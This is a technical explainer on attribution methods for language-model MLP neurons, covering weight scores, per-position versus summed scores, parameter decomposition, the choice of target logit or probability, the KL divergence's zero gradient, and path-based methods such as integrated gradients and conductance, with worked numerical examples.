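where σ is the logistic function. For g = 2 the factor in brackets is about 1.24, so the gate weights overstate the neuron's score by a quarter. At g ≈ −1.28 it is zero, and for g = −3 it is about −1.86, which reverses the sign. The reversal occurs because SiLU reaches its lowest point near −1.28 and then rises back towards zero as its input becomes more negative. Shrinking the gate weights slightly at g = −3 moves the gate's input closer to zero, and the neuron's activation becomes larger in size. With a ReLU gate the identity would hold, since halving the input of a ReLU halves its output.

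One should not add up the scores of all three sets of weights, because the up and down weights each account for the neuron's whole contribution and the total would count it at least twice.

The identities hold only for a zero baseline. A counterfactual prompt changes activations but not weights, so a weight has no counterfactual value to subtract. There are also far more weights than neurons to score, since each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights, for a total of about 5.6 billion in the MLPs. Weight scores add nothing to neuron scores for deciding which neurons matter, but they are useful for choosing particular weights to edit or delete, and they can show which later computations a neuron feeds.

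### One neuron at two token positions

A weight acts at every position in the text, so its gradient adds up the contributions from all of them. Summing the scores of a neuron's outgoing weights over a whole prompt therefore gives Σ_t h_t · ∂target/∂h_t, where h_t is the neuron's activation at position t. Weight scoring treats a neuron as one unit across all positions, whereas Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as separate components.

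Scoring a neuron separately at each position can produce a different list from summing its scores across positions. For example, a neuron might score +2.0 at "athlete" and −1.8 at "managers" in "The athlete that the managers like". Both scores are large, but their sum is only 0.2. The sum is the correct first-order estimate for ablating the neuron at every position at once. Unlike adding scores across layers, it doesn't count any effect twice, because activations in the same layer at different positions do not influence each other. But a researcher who saw only the 0.2 would miss that the neuron has strong and opposite effects on the two nouns.

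Scoring each token position separately is useful for studying how information moves through a sentence, such as where the model represents that the subject is plural and when that information reaches the verb. It works best with templated sentences, where the subject is always in the same position, so one can average the scores at each position over hundreds of sentences. Averaging by position isn't meaningful in ordinary text, because the fifth token of one document has nothing to do with the fifth token of another.

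Treating a neuron as one unit across all token positions suits questions about the neuron itself. Deleting it, editing its weights or describing what it responds to involves every position at once. Neuron counts are also easier to compare between prompts of different lengths this way, because scoring each position separately makes the number of candidates grow with prompt length.

The reported size of a circuit depends on whether a paper counts neurons or neuron-and-position pairs. A circuit with 200 pairs may contain considerably fewer than 200 distinct neurons, and ablating those neurons at every position is a larger intervention than ablating only the selected pairs. A paper should therefore state which it counted, and a test should ablate the same units that the score ranked.

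### Parameter decomposition

Neurons and single weights are units defined by the architecture. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed learning the units instead. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits a network's weights into parameter components, each a full set of weights for the whole network. The components are trained to add up to the original weights, with each one as simple as possible and as few as possible needed for any given input. The method relies on the network not using all of its weights on every input. Weights have no effect when they read from directions in which the current activations are zero, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) explains.

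Training such a decomposition requires estimating which components the network uses on each input. Removing the components one by one would be too slow, as it is for neurons, but a gradient can provide the estimate. A component's first-order score is the sum, over all weights, of the component's value for that weight times the weight's gradient. If the component has only one nonzero weight, the score is weight times gradient, and if the component is a neuron's column of W_down, it is the neuron score. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), APD used gradient attributions to rank the components, added up the top k, ran the network again with only those, and trained them to reproduce the original output.

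Bushnaq and colleagues dropped this step in their successor method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). They gave three reasons for replacing APD. Storing many components that are each as large as the network takes too much memory. The results depended heavily on k, the number of components an input should need, which nobody knows in advance for a realistic model. And gradient attributions are often poor estimates of a component's real effect.

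SPD breaks each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, each of which can be stored as two vectors. A small network predicts how important each of these pieces is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and trains the decomposed model to give the same output as the original. A penalty pushes g towards zero, so a piece keeps a high g only if shrinking it would change the output.

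SPD can detect important pieces that a gradient score misses. Suppose the output stays the same until a piece shrinks below 40% of its original size. The gradient at full size is zero, so the piece would look unimportant by a gradient score. If SPD predicted g = 0, about 40% of the random multipliers would fall below 0.4 and the output would change, so training would raise g. SPD also shrinks many pieces in the same run, which can reveal two pieces that each compensate when the other shrinks. It still uses backpropagation to train the decomposition, but it measures importance by how the output changes when the pieces shrink.

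Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small artificial models where they knew the correct decomposition or had strong expectations about it. In a model that represents five features in two dimensions, SPD recovered the direction of every mechanism almost perfectly and its size to within about 1%, while APD's components were about 10% too small. When they added an extra matrix in the middle of the model, SPD still succeeded but APD failed.

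These experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from dropping gradients, because SPD also changed the shape of the components and removed k. Bushnaq and colleagues blamed a badly chosen k for at least one of APD's mistakes. The later method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also relies on ablation, so this line of research has not returned to gradient attributions. The lesson does not transfer directly to neuron scores, because a wrong attribution during APD's training can change the components themselves. A wrong neuron score does not change the neuron, so a later ablation can correct the mistake.

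### Are neurons the right unit?

One of the artificial models in these experiments shows why many researchers doubt it. The model has 50 neurons and must compute a separate nonlinear function for each of 100 inputs. Giving each neuron one function would leave half the functions uncomputed, so the model spreads every function over several neurons, and every neuron helps compute several functions. SPD found 100 pieces in the first MLP matrix, one for each function, each connected to many neurons.

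If language models work like this, a ranking of neurons can miss an important concept because its contribution is spread across many neurons. Suppose one concept contributes 3.0 to the target through 100 neurons that score 0.03 each, and another contributes 0.5 through a single neuron. A list with a cutoff of 0.1 would include the second concept's neuron but none of the first's. An SAE feature that represented the first concept would have a single score of 3.0.

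Zhang and colleagues attribute such mixtures to superposition, the standard explanation, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning them to nearly perpendicular directions. An SAE tries to recover these directions.

Several research groups challenged this view in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model that much of the case relied on. He attributes these neurons mainly to flaws in the architecture and to weak tools. A follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs.

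Tigges and colleagues found that ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When it simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

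The ablation result matters most for attribution, because it suggests that a short list can cover most of what the neurons do on a given input. But it is an average over text, and a small rise in average loss could hide a large effect on a rare behaviour. Random text is an easy comparison, which makes the 95% less impressive. The descriptions work best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

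Earlier studies mostly judged neurons by what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what neurons add to the output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common, but the neuron promotes the token "John" for both. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time.

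A neuron can have several meanings and still get an accurate attribution score, because the score estimates only the neuron's effect on one target for one prompt. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone labels the neuron and assumes that the label holds for every prompt.

Shone and Dunlap studied factual recall and usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. The neurons were readable because they generally represented related concepts, but a list with a high cutoff could leave out much of their combined contribution.

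Researchers still dispute how many neurons have a single meaning. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023 and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for the much newer Qwen3-32B is about 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda objected that the essay that gives these estimates defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of a neuron, since it might behave unexpectedly in combination with others. This is a serious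 problem for safety work. testingthewaters, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), recalls that one purpose of the field was to anticipate harmful behaviour before it appears, and a description that fits ordinary text may not cover the unusual situation in which such behaviour occurs.

Arora and colleagues mention two problems with learned features besides the reconstruction error. One concept can split into several features, and using SAEs throughout a model's training adds computation. Trained tools also do not always outperform individual neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without gradients, based on the texts that activate them and on their outputs. These neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about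 as well as trained methods did.

Neurons are a sensible starting point for attribution scores because they need no extra training and have no reconstruction error. If a suitable SAE exists, scoring its features as well takes little extra work. An SAE trained on h rewrites it as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a coefficient, plus an error. A feature's score is its coefficient times the dot product of its direction with the gradient, which the backward pass has already computed for the neurons. The feature scores, together with the scores for the error and any constant term, add up to the same layer total as the neuron scores. If a high-scoring feature is spread over many low-scoring neurons, the neuron list has missed its contribution, and if the error has a large score, the SAE has missed something too.

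## Choosing the output to differentiate

A backward pass starts from a single number, but a language model outputs a vector of logits, one for each token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 in Llama-3.1-8B). Computing an attribution score therefore requires a formula that reduces the logits to one number, the target. The choice of target affects the gradients but not the activations, so two targets can rank the same neurons differently on the same prompt.

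### Targets as directions in logit space

A neuron affects the target only through the logits. Let c_v = (h − b)·∂ℓ_v/∂h be its first-order contribution to the logit of token v. By the chain rule, the neuron's score is

score = Σ_v c_v · ∂target/∂ℓ_v

The derivatives ∂target/∂ℓ_v form a direction in logit space, with one number per token. In the table below, w is the token of interest and p(v) is the model's probability for token v.

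| Target | Derivative with respect to each logit |
|---|---|
| Logit of w | 1 for w, 0 for the rest |
| Log probability of w | 1 − p(w) for w, −p(v) for every other token v |
| Probability of w | The same numbers multiplied by p(w) |
| Logit of w minus logit of u | 1 for w, −1 for u, 0 for the rest |
| Sum of the top k logits | 1 for each of the k tokens, 0 for the rest |
| Loss on the actual next token y | p(y) − 1 for y, p(v) for every other token v |

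The loss is the negative log probability of the next token in the text, so its attribution scores are the log-probability scores with the sign reversed.

For example, suppose a model can continue "The parents" only with "are", "were" or "is", and gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A plural neuron adds 1 to the logits of "are" and "were" and subtracts 1 from the logit of "is". A present-tense neuron adds 1 to "are" and "is" and subtracts 1 from "were". A third neuron adds 2 to all three logits.

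| Target | Plural neuron | Present-tense neuron | Uniform neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "are" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of the top two logits | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Logit of "are" minus logit of "is" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Log probability of "are" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Probability of "are" | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Loss, if the text continues with "were" | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0 |

The logit difference measures only the choice between plural and singular, so the present-tense neuron scores zero. With log probability, the present-tense neuron scores three times as high as the plural neuron, because the main alternative to "are" is "were". Log probability is the better target for finding everything that makes the model choose "are", and the logit difference is better for studying agreement.

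The uniform neuron doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but it gets the highest score when the target is a logit or a sum of logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this problem in an image classifier by adding the same term, computed from units in a corner of a late layer, to every logit. The probabilities stayed the same, but heat maps based on the logits were badly distorted. Something similar can happen in an unaltered language model. In GPT-2 the raw logit of the target token is around −100, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that if a method's scores must add up to the target, they will include this arbitrary offset. The paper subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary, which removes the uniform neuron's score.

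Arora and colleagues used the sum of the top five logits to study questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". This target doesn't require a wrong answer for comparison, and it finds neurons that support any of the leading candidates. But if a neuron adds 1 to one of the five logits and subtracts 1 from another, the effects cancel, even if the neuron determines which answer ranks first.

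### What a logit difference can miss

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. One reason is that the logits are a roughly linear function of the residual stream. A component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of the wrong name therefore changes the logit difference by the same amount whatever the other components do, but its effect on the probability depends on how confident the model already was.

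A logit difference also fully counts the suppression of a wrong answer. If a neuron lowers a wrong option's logit by 3 and that option has a probability of 0.001, the neuron's score rises by 3 for the logit difference but only 0.003 for the right answer's log probability. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) makes the same point about patching experiments on multiple-choice questions, where suppressed options and irrelevant tokens all end up with probabilities near zero.

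The logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. Suppose the difference between the right and wrong names is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the counterfactual one. A patch that damages the counterfactual run so that all logits become equal brings the difference to 0. This looks like half of a full recovery, even though the patch carried no information about the right name. Scoring the two logits separately, each relative to the vocabulary's average, would reveal the problem but require one more backward pass.

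When a prompt has several plausible wrong answers, Nanda suggests comparing the right answer with a group of similar tokens, such as the other options in a multiple-choice question or the first tokens of other European capitals. He also suggests using an internal quantity as the target, such as the activation of a later neuron whose role is known. The gradient then passes through fewer layers, which should make the linear approximation more accurate.

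### Saturation of the softmax

Probabilities and log probabilities become almost flat as functions of the logits once the model is confident. For example, if a prompt has only two possible next tokens and the correct one's logit is 6 higher than the other's, the correct token's probability is σ(6), or 0.9975. If one neuron has a linear effect on that difference and contributes 4 of the 6, removing it lowers the probability to σ(2), or 0.8808.

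| Target | Intact model | Neuron removed | Actual fall | First-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Log probability | −0.0025 | −0.1269 | 0.124 | 0.0099 |
| Probability | 0.9975 | 0.8808 | 0.117 | 0.0099 |

With two tokens, the log probability's slope with respect to the logit difference is 1 − p, and the probability's slope is p(1 − p). Both are about 0.0025 at a logit difference of 6, and multiplying them by 4 gives the scores in the table. The scores for log probability and probability are about twelve times too small because the slope at 6 is much lower than the average slope between 2 and 6.

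With two tokens, this error does not change the ranking of neurons within the prompt, because both scores equal the logit-difference score times a factor that is the same for every neuron. It matters when someone applies a fixed cutoff or averages scores over prompts. Suppose neuron X contributes 4 to the logit difference on the confident prompt and nothing on a second prompt, where the model is undecided and p is 0.5. Neuron Y contributes nothing on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second. With the logit difference as the target, X averages 2.0 and Y averages 0.25. With log probability, X averages 0.005 and Y averages 0.125, which makes Y look 25 times as important as X.

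Log probability gives the most weight to prompts that the model gets wrong, since 1 − p is then close to 1. Probability gives the most weight to prompts where p is near 0.5. Either might suit someone studying the model's errors, but both give little weight to the prompts on which it performs best. One remedy is to rescale the scores before averaging. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) uses the answer's probability as the target and divides each neuron's score by the total over all neurons, which makes scores comparable across questions. Dividing by the sum of absolute values is safer when positive and negative scores nearly cancel.

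With a full vocabulary, the targets are no longer multiples of one another, and the ranking within a prompt can change, as in the example with "The parents". Saturation still only scales all the neurons' scores on a prompt by a common factor. The log odds of w, log p(w) − log(1 − p(w)), has a gradient with respect to the logits equal to that of the log probability divided by 1 − p(w). It therefore ranks the neurons on one prompt exactly as log probability does, but its scores do not shrink as the model becomes confident. The log odds also does not require choosing a wrong answer, so it is a reasonable target for averaging over open-ended text.

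The choice of output matters even for methods that don't use gradients. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched groups of five MLP layers in GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts. When the prompt was corrupted by swapping in a different subject, the relative effect of the subject's last token was 4.33 measured by probability and 1.22 measured by logit difference. When the corruption was random noise, the figures were 1.74 and 0.77. A patch that recovers half of the difference in log probability can barely change the probability. Nanda suspects that this is why an influential earlier study of factual recall had to patch ten layers at once.

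Researchers working on image classifiers have also debated whether to differentiate logits or probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities but suggests logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. Probabilities are safer with methods that average the gradient along a path, because the path can pass through regions where the softmax is not flat. Probabilities can also be better when an image contains two objects. In an example from *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), the heat map for the "tiger cat" logit wrongly highlights a boxer dog. The paper proves that using the probability subtracts the heat maps of the other classes, as the negative entries in the log probability's direction do for tokens.

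### Why the KL divergence gives a score of zero

The KL divergence measures how far the modified model's next-token distribution p is from the original distribution q:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_v q(v) log(q(v)/p(v))

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It doesn't require a correct answer, so it works for any text. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives another reason to prefer it. Selecting components to maximise a task-specific measure can produce a circuit that performs the task more strongly than the full model, whereas the KL divergence penalises changes in either direction.

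The divergence's derivative with respect to the logit of token v is p(v) − q(v). Before any intervention, p and q are the same, so this derivative is zero for every token and the first-order score is zero for every neuron. In the two-token example, removing the neuron raises the divergence from 0 to 0.115, but the score is exactly 0. Rescaling cannot fix this. Syed and colleagues explain that the unmodified model is at the divergence's global minimum, and they used task-specific targets instead.

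The KL divergence's gradient is zero only because it is taken at the model's own output. Nanda's form of attribution patching takes the gradient on the counterfactual prompt instead, so the direction is the counterfactual distribution minus the original one, which is zero only if the two prompts give the same predictions. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) makes the KL divergence usable by averaging gradients over blends of the two inputs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) mentions another advantage of this approach, that later tests of a circuit often measure the KL divergence too.

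Without a second prompt, one could use the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. For a neuron that contributes c_v to the logit of each token v, this term is half the variance of c_v under the model's probabilities. It equals half the average squared log-probability score over next tokens sampled from the model's predictions, so estimating it takes one backward pass per sampled token. In the two-token example, the term is 0.020, well below the true value of 0.115, because it also shrinks with saturation.

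### A comparison of eight scores

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, compared eight ways of scoring neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They used each score to select five neurons per layer at the last token of each prompt, with about a million prompts in total. For each score, they then clustered neurons that were often selected together in the first 30 of the model's 32 layers, and kept clusters of 2 to 128 neurons.

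The comparison measured coverage, the percentage of prompts for which at least one group passed three tests within the same set of layers. Setting the group's neurons to zero had to change the output distribution by a KL divergence of at least 0.7. Removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers had to change it by at most 0.2. Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers, including the group, had to change it by at least 0.7, because otherwise passing the second test would prove little. The second and third tests left in place a small fixed set of neurons that score highly on many prompts.

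Shilov and colleagues tested all the scores on the same 852,263 prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. They added groups one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most new prompts. The table shows the coverage reached within the first 10,000 groups. All scores use absolute values, and the baseline activation is zero except where the activation is standardised.

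| Score | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction's log probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the log probability of the next token in the text | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient of the top prediction's log probability, without the activation | 6.31% |
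| Activation × length of the neuron's output vector, without a gradient | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

For the shuffled baseline, Shilov and colleagues took the successful groups from the best score and swapped neurons between them within each layer. This kept the groups' sizes and layers, and how often each neuron appeared. None of the three scores without a gradient beat this baseline. The shuffled groups still contain only neurons the best score selected, which may explain why they do slightly better than groups of merely active neurons.

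Including a gradient mattered far more than the choice of target. Replacing the top prediction with the next token in the text or with the margin lowered coverage by only 1.06 and 1.20 percentage points. Leaving out the gradient lowered it by more than 7 points, and leaving out the activation by 3.63.

Three features of the experiment may explain why the margin ranked last among the three targets despite being a logit difference, though the experiment did not test these explanations separately. First, each prompt contributes five neurons per layer however small its scores are, so saturation cannot reduce a confident prompt's influence. This removes one of the logit difference's main advantages. Second, the runner-up in ordinary text is often another acceptable word, unlike the incorrect verb form in an agreement task. Third, the coverage tests measure changes to the whole distribution, but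 a neuron that raises both leading tokens equally against all the others has a margin score of zero.

Using the next token in the text as the target differs from using the model's top prediction only where that prediction is wrong. On those prompts, the score measures support for a token to which the model assigns a lower probability, while the tests still measure whether a group preserves the model's own prediction. This target might do better on coverage if the tests measured the loss on real text.

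Standardising the activation reduces coverage only slightly, but it makes the product of activation and gradient depend on the neuron's arbitrary scale, as the gradient alone does. This happens because standardising removes the scale from the activation but not from the gradient.

This is one of the few direct comparisons of targets for individual neurons, but it covers only one model and one use, which is finding groups of neurons that recur across prompts. A target that works well for this may not be the best for explaining a single answer. The scores and ablations also apply only to the final token position. Shilov and colleagues note that for "2+5=", some of the relevant neurons may process the numbers at earlier positions. The comparison also did not include raw logits, probabilities, or gradients averaged along a path.

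### Answers of several tokens

Almost all research on circuits uses tasks with one-token answers, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) observes. Many real answers are longer. The usual target for a known answer y₁, …, y_n to a prompt x is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities,

Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

which equals the log probability of the whole answer. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) and *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) use this sum to score the words of a prompt, and it works equally well for neurons. One appends the answer to the prompt, runs the model once, and takes one backward pass from the sum.

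Saturation can help when the target is a sum of log-probabilities over several tokens. Nanda gives the example of a name split into "Ne" and "el". Once the model has seen "Ne", it can predict "el" even if it never worked out whose name belongs there. If the probabilities are 0.3 for "Ne" and 0.99 for "el", the derivatives with respect to the two tokens' own logits are 0.7 and 0.01, so the score mostly reflects the choice of name. A sum of logits would give both tokens equal weight. However, an unlikely but unimportant token, such as an unusual line break, can dominate the sum of log-probabilities, so such tokens are better left out of the target.

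With two candidate answers, one can subtract the sum of one answer's token log-probabilities from the other's. Tokens the answers share at the start cancel, and the first token that differs contributes an ordinary logit difference. The remaining tokens follow different text, so they need a second forward pass, and their log-probabilities often reflect little more than how to finish each word. For "New Delhi" and "New York", it is therefore simpler to add "New" to the prompt and use the difference between the logits of the next tokens. This doesn't work if the answers first differ in an uninformative word, as "a doctor" and "the nurse" do. Such pairs need the full sums or prompts that already contain the article.

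For longer passages, the target can be a single value for the whole text or a separate value for each token. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* makes the same distinction for patching, and describes token-by-token measurement as suited to local behaviour and joint measurement as suited to dependencies across the answer. Both of its measures use the KL divergence, so a gradient version would need a starting point other than the model's own output.

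Some evidence favours using the whole text when the behaviour extends over several words. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) built steering vectors from attribution scores and measured how they changed the logits of the continuation's tokens relative to the vocabulary's average. Vectors based on the full continuation had the largest effect, shifting these relative logits by an average of −0.093 when subtracted and 0.232 when added. Vectors based on single tokens had smaller and noisier effects, though generally in the same direction. However, that experiment scored learned features rather than individual neurons, and a neuron that matters for only one word could be missed when scores are totalled over the whole text. Computing per-token scores for a few examples would show whether this happens, and takes one backward pass per token.

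## Averaging the gradient along a path: integrated gradients and conductance

Activation times gradient uses the slope at a single point, so it gives zero wherever the output is flat. Bau Lab's course notes on attribution, *Week 7*, list this saturation as a weakness of both the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input. Integrated gradients (IG) instead averages the slope over many points between a baseline and the actual value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed the method in 2017 for scoring a model's inputs. Other researchers have since adapted it to neurons in several ways, and these adaptations can give the same neuron different scores.

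### Integrated gradients for inputs

Let x be the model's input, x′ a baseline input and F the target. The score of input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the inputs move together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values. The integral is the average slope along that line, so IG is the basic score with this average in place of the slope at the actual input. In a language model, the inputs are the coordinates of the token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token. The baseline can be the embeddings of a counterfactual prompt.

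In a notebook on attribution methods, Potts runs an example from the original paper, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1, but the slope is 0, so input times gradient is also 0. Along the path from a baseline of 0 to x = 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, so IG is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

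This always works. By the chain rule, F changes along the path at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i, and integrating that rate gives

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is usually called completeness. It is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit, which is another name for the necessity test.

### From inputs to neurons

The 2017 paper did not apply IG to internal units. An appendix by Arora and colleagues describes the versions that followed. Below, y is a neuron's activation on the original prompt and y′ is its baseline value.

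Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed, keeps the path through the inputs and counts only the part of the gradient that passes through the neuron:

Cond_y = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · ∂y/∂x_i dα

Computed literally, this takes the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input at every step, which uses a great deal of memory. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje found a cheaper equivalent in 2018. The terms (x_i − x′_i) · ∂y/∂x_i add up to dy/dα, the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the path, so

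Cond_y = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · dy/dα dα ≈ Σ_k ∂F/∂y(x⁽ᵏ⁾) · [y(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − y(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)]

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the blend of the two inputs after k of n steps. At each step, one forward pass gives every neuron's activation and one backward pass gives every gradient.

IG-inputs, the method that Hanna and colleagues introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, uses the same blends but averages the gradient first and multiplies by the neuron's total change at the end:

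IG-inputs_y = (y − y′) · (1/n) Σ_k ∂F/∂y(x⁽ᵏ⁾)

Arora and colleagues consider this a misspecified version of conductance. The two give roughly the same score if the neuron's activation changes at a steady rate along the path.

IG-activations, from Marks and colleagues, leaves the inputs alone and moves the activation itself:

IG-activations_y = (y − y′) · (1/n) Σ_k ∂F/∂y(x, with y set to y′ + (k/n)(y − y′))

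Earlier layers keep their values from the original prompt, and the model recomputes the later layers. Arora and colleagues used this version in their subject–verb agreement experiments.

The knowledge-neuron score has the same form but is several years older. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT-base prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and scored the neurons at the position of the blank. Their target was the probability P of the right answer, and their baseline was zero:

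Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα ≈ (w̄/m) Σ_k ∂P((k/m)w̄)/∂w

Here w̄ is the neuron's actual activation, P(αw̄) is the probability when the neuron's activation is set to αw̄, and m is 20. Dai and colleagues then kept the neurons that scored highly on most phrasings of the same fact. Later researchers have disputed whether such neurons store the fact.

Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29.03% on average, compared with 1.47% for neurons selected by activation alone. This supports using a gradient but does not show that averaging it helped, because the comparison did not include activation times gradient.

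An open-source replication, *knowledge-neurons*, extends the method to GPT-style models, where it scores the neurons at the last position of the prompt. If the answer has several tokens, the code repeats the calculation for each token and averages the results.

### Moving one neuron is the same as ablating it

Read literally, the formulas for IG-activations and knowledge neurons move one neuron and hold the rest of its layer at its actual values. The target is then a function f of a single number. With actual value h and baseline b, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

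(h − b) · ∫₀¹ f′(b + α(h − b)) dα = f(h) − f(b)

The right-hand side is the exact effect of resetting the neuron to its baseline. For example, Dai and colleagues' score reduces to P(w̄) − P(0), the fall in probability from setting the neuron to zero. Once f(h) is known, a single forward pass gives f(b), while the path method needs a forward and a backward pass for each step and only approximates the same effect.

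Averaging along a path is therefore useful only when many neurons change together. Suppose the target is f = min(h₁ + h₂, 1), both neurons are at 1, and the baseline is zero. Either neuron alone can bring the output to its maximum.

- At (1, 1) the output is flat, so activation times gradient gives both neurons 0.
- If h₁ moves from 0 to 1 while h₂ stays at 1, the output is 1 all along the path. The score of h₁ is 0, and by symmetry so is that of h₂.
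- If both move together, the output is 2α until α reaches 0.5 and is flat from there on. The average slope is 0.5 for each neuron, so both score 0.5.

The joint scores add up to 1, the effect of resetting both neurons. The table compares this target with one that requires both neurons.

| Target at (1, 1) | Activation × gradient | Path for one neuron | Joint path |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(h₁ + h₂, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
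| h₁ × h₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The joint path finds the two redundant neurons that both other scores miss, but it gives the same scores when both neurons are required. So we can't tell from a joint score of 0.5 whether ablating that neuron alone would remove the whole effect or none of it.

Conductance and IG-inputs also move many neurons together, though not necessarily at the same speed. Suppose that, as the embeddings blend from the baseline prompt to the original one, h₁ rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the path and h₂ does so during the second half. If the target is min(h₁ + h₂, 1), it has already reached its maximum when h₂ starts to rise, so conductance gives 1 to h₁ and 0 to h₂. IG-inputs gives both neurons 0.5, because it multiplies each neuron's total change of 1 by the average slope of 0.5.

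Conductance thus depends on the order in which neurons become active on blended embeddings that correspond to no real text. It can give a large score to a neuron whose activation is the same on both prompts, if the activation rises and falls again along the path between them. IG-inputs gives that neuron a score of 0, as does activation patching. Conductance keeps completeness, which IG-inputs generally loses, but in a transformer the neurons of one MLP layer account for only part of the total, because the residual stream carries the rest past them.

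### How many neurons move in practice

Dai and colleagues' formula describes moving one neuron, but their running time is too short for them to have moved the neurons one by one. BERT-base has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total. Finding the knowledge neurons for a fact with nine prompts took an average of 13.3 seconds on Nvidia V100 GPUs. A separate 20-step path for each neuron would need about 6.6 million gradient evaluations per fact, or 500,000 per second, which is far too many for that hardware. Moving one whole layer at a time would need 2,160 evaluations, or about 160 per second.

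The replication's running time supports the same conclusion. According to its documentation, the whole dataset takes "a day or so" on a good GPU. Dai and colleagues put the dataset at 253,448 prompts, so using a separate path for each neuron would require about 187 billion evaluations.

Arora and colleagues' formula for IG-activations is also written for a single neuron, yet they count ten backward passes for the method. Ten passes would score only one neuron if each neuron moved alone, which suggests that they moved many together. Their code builds on that of Marks and colleagues, so the earlier experiments probably moved many units together as well. The natural choice is to move one layer at a time, because fixing the later layers too would cut off an early neuron's effect through them. In that case, Llama-3.1-8B would need ten backward passes for each of its 32 MLP layers.

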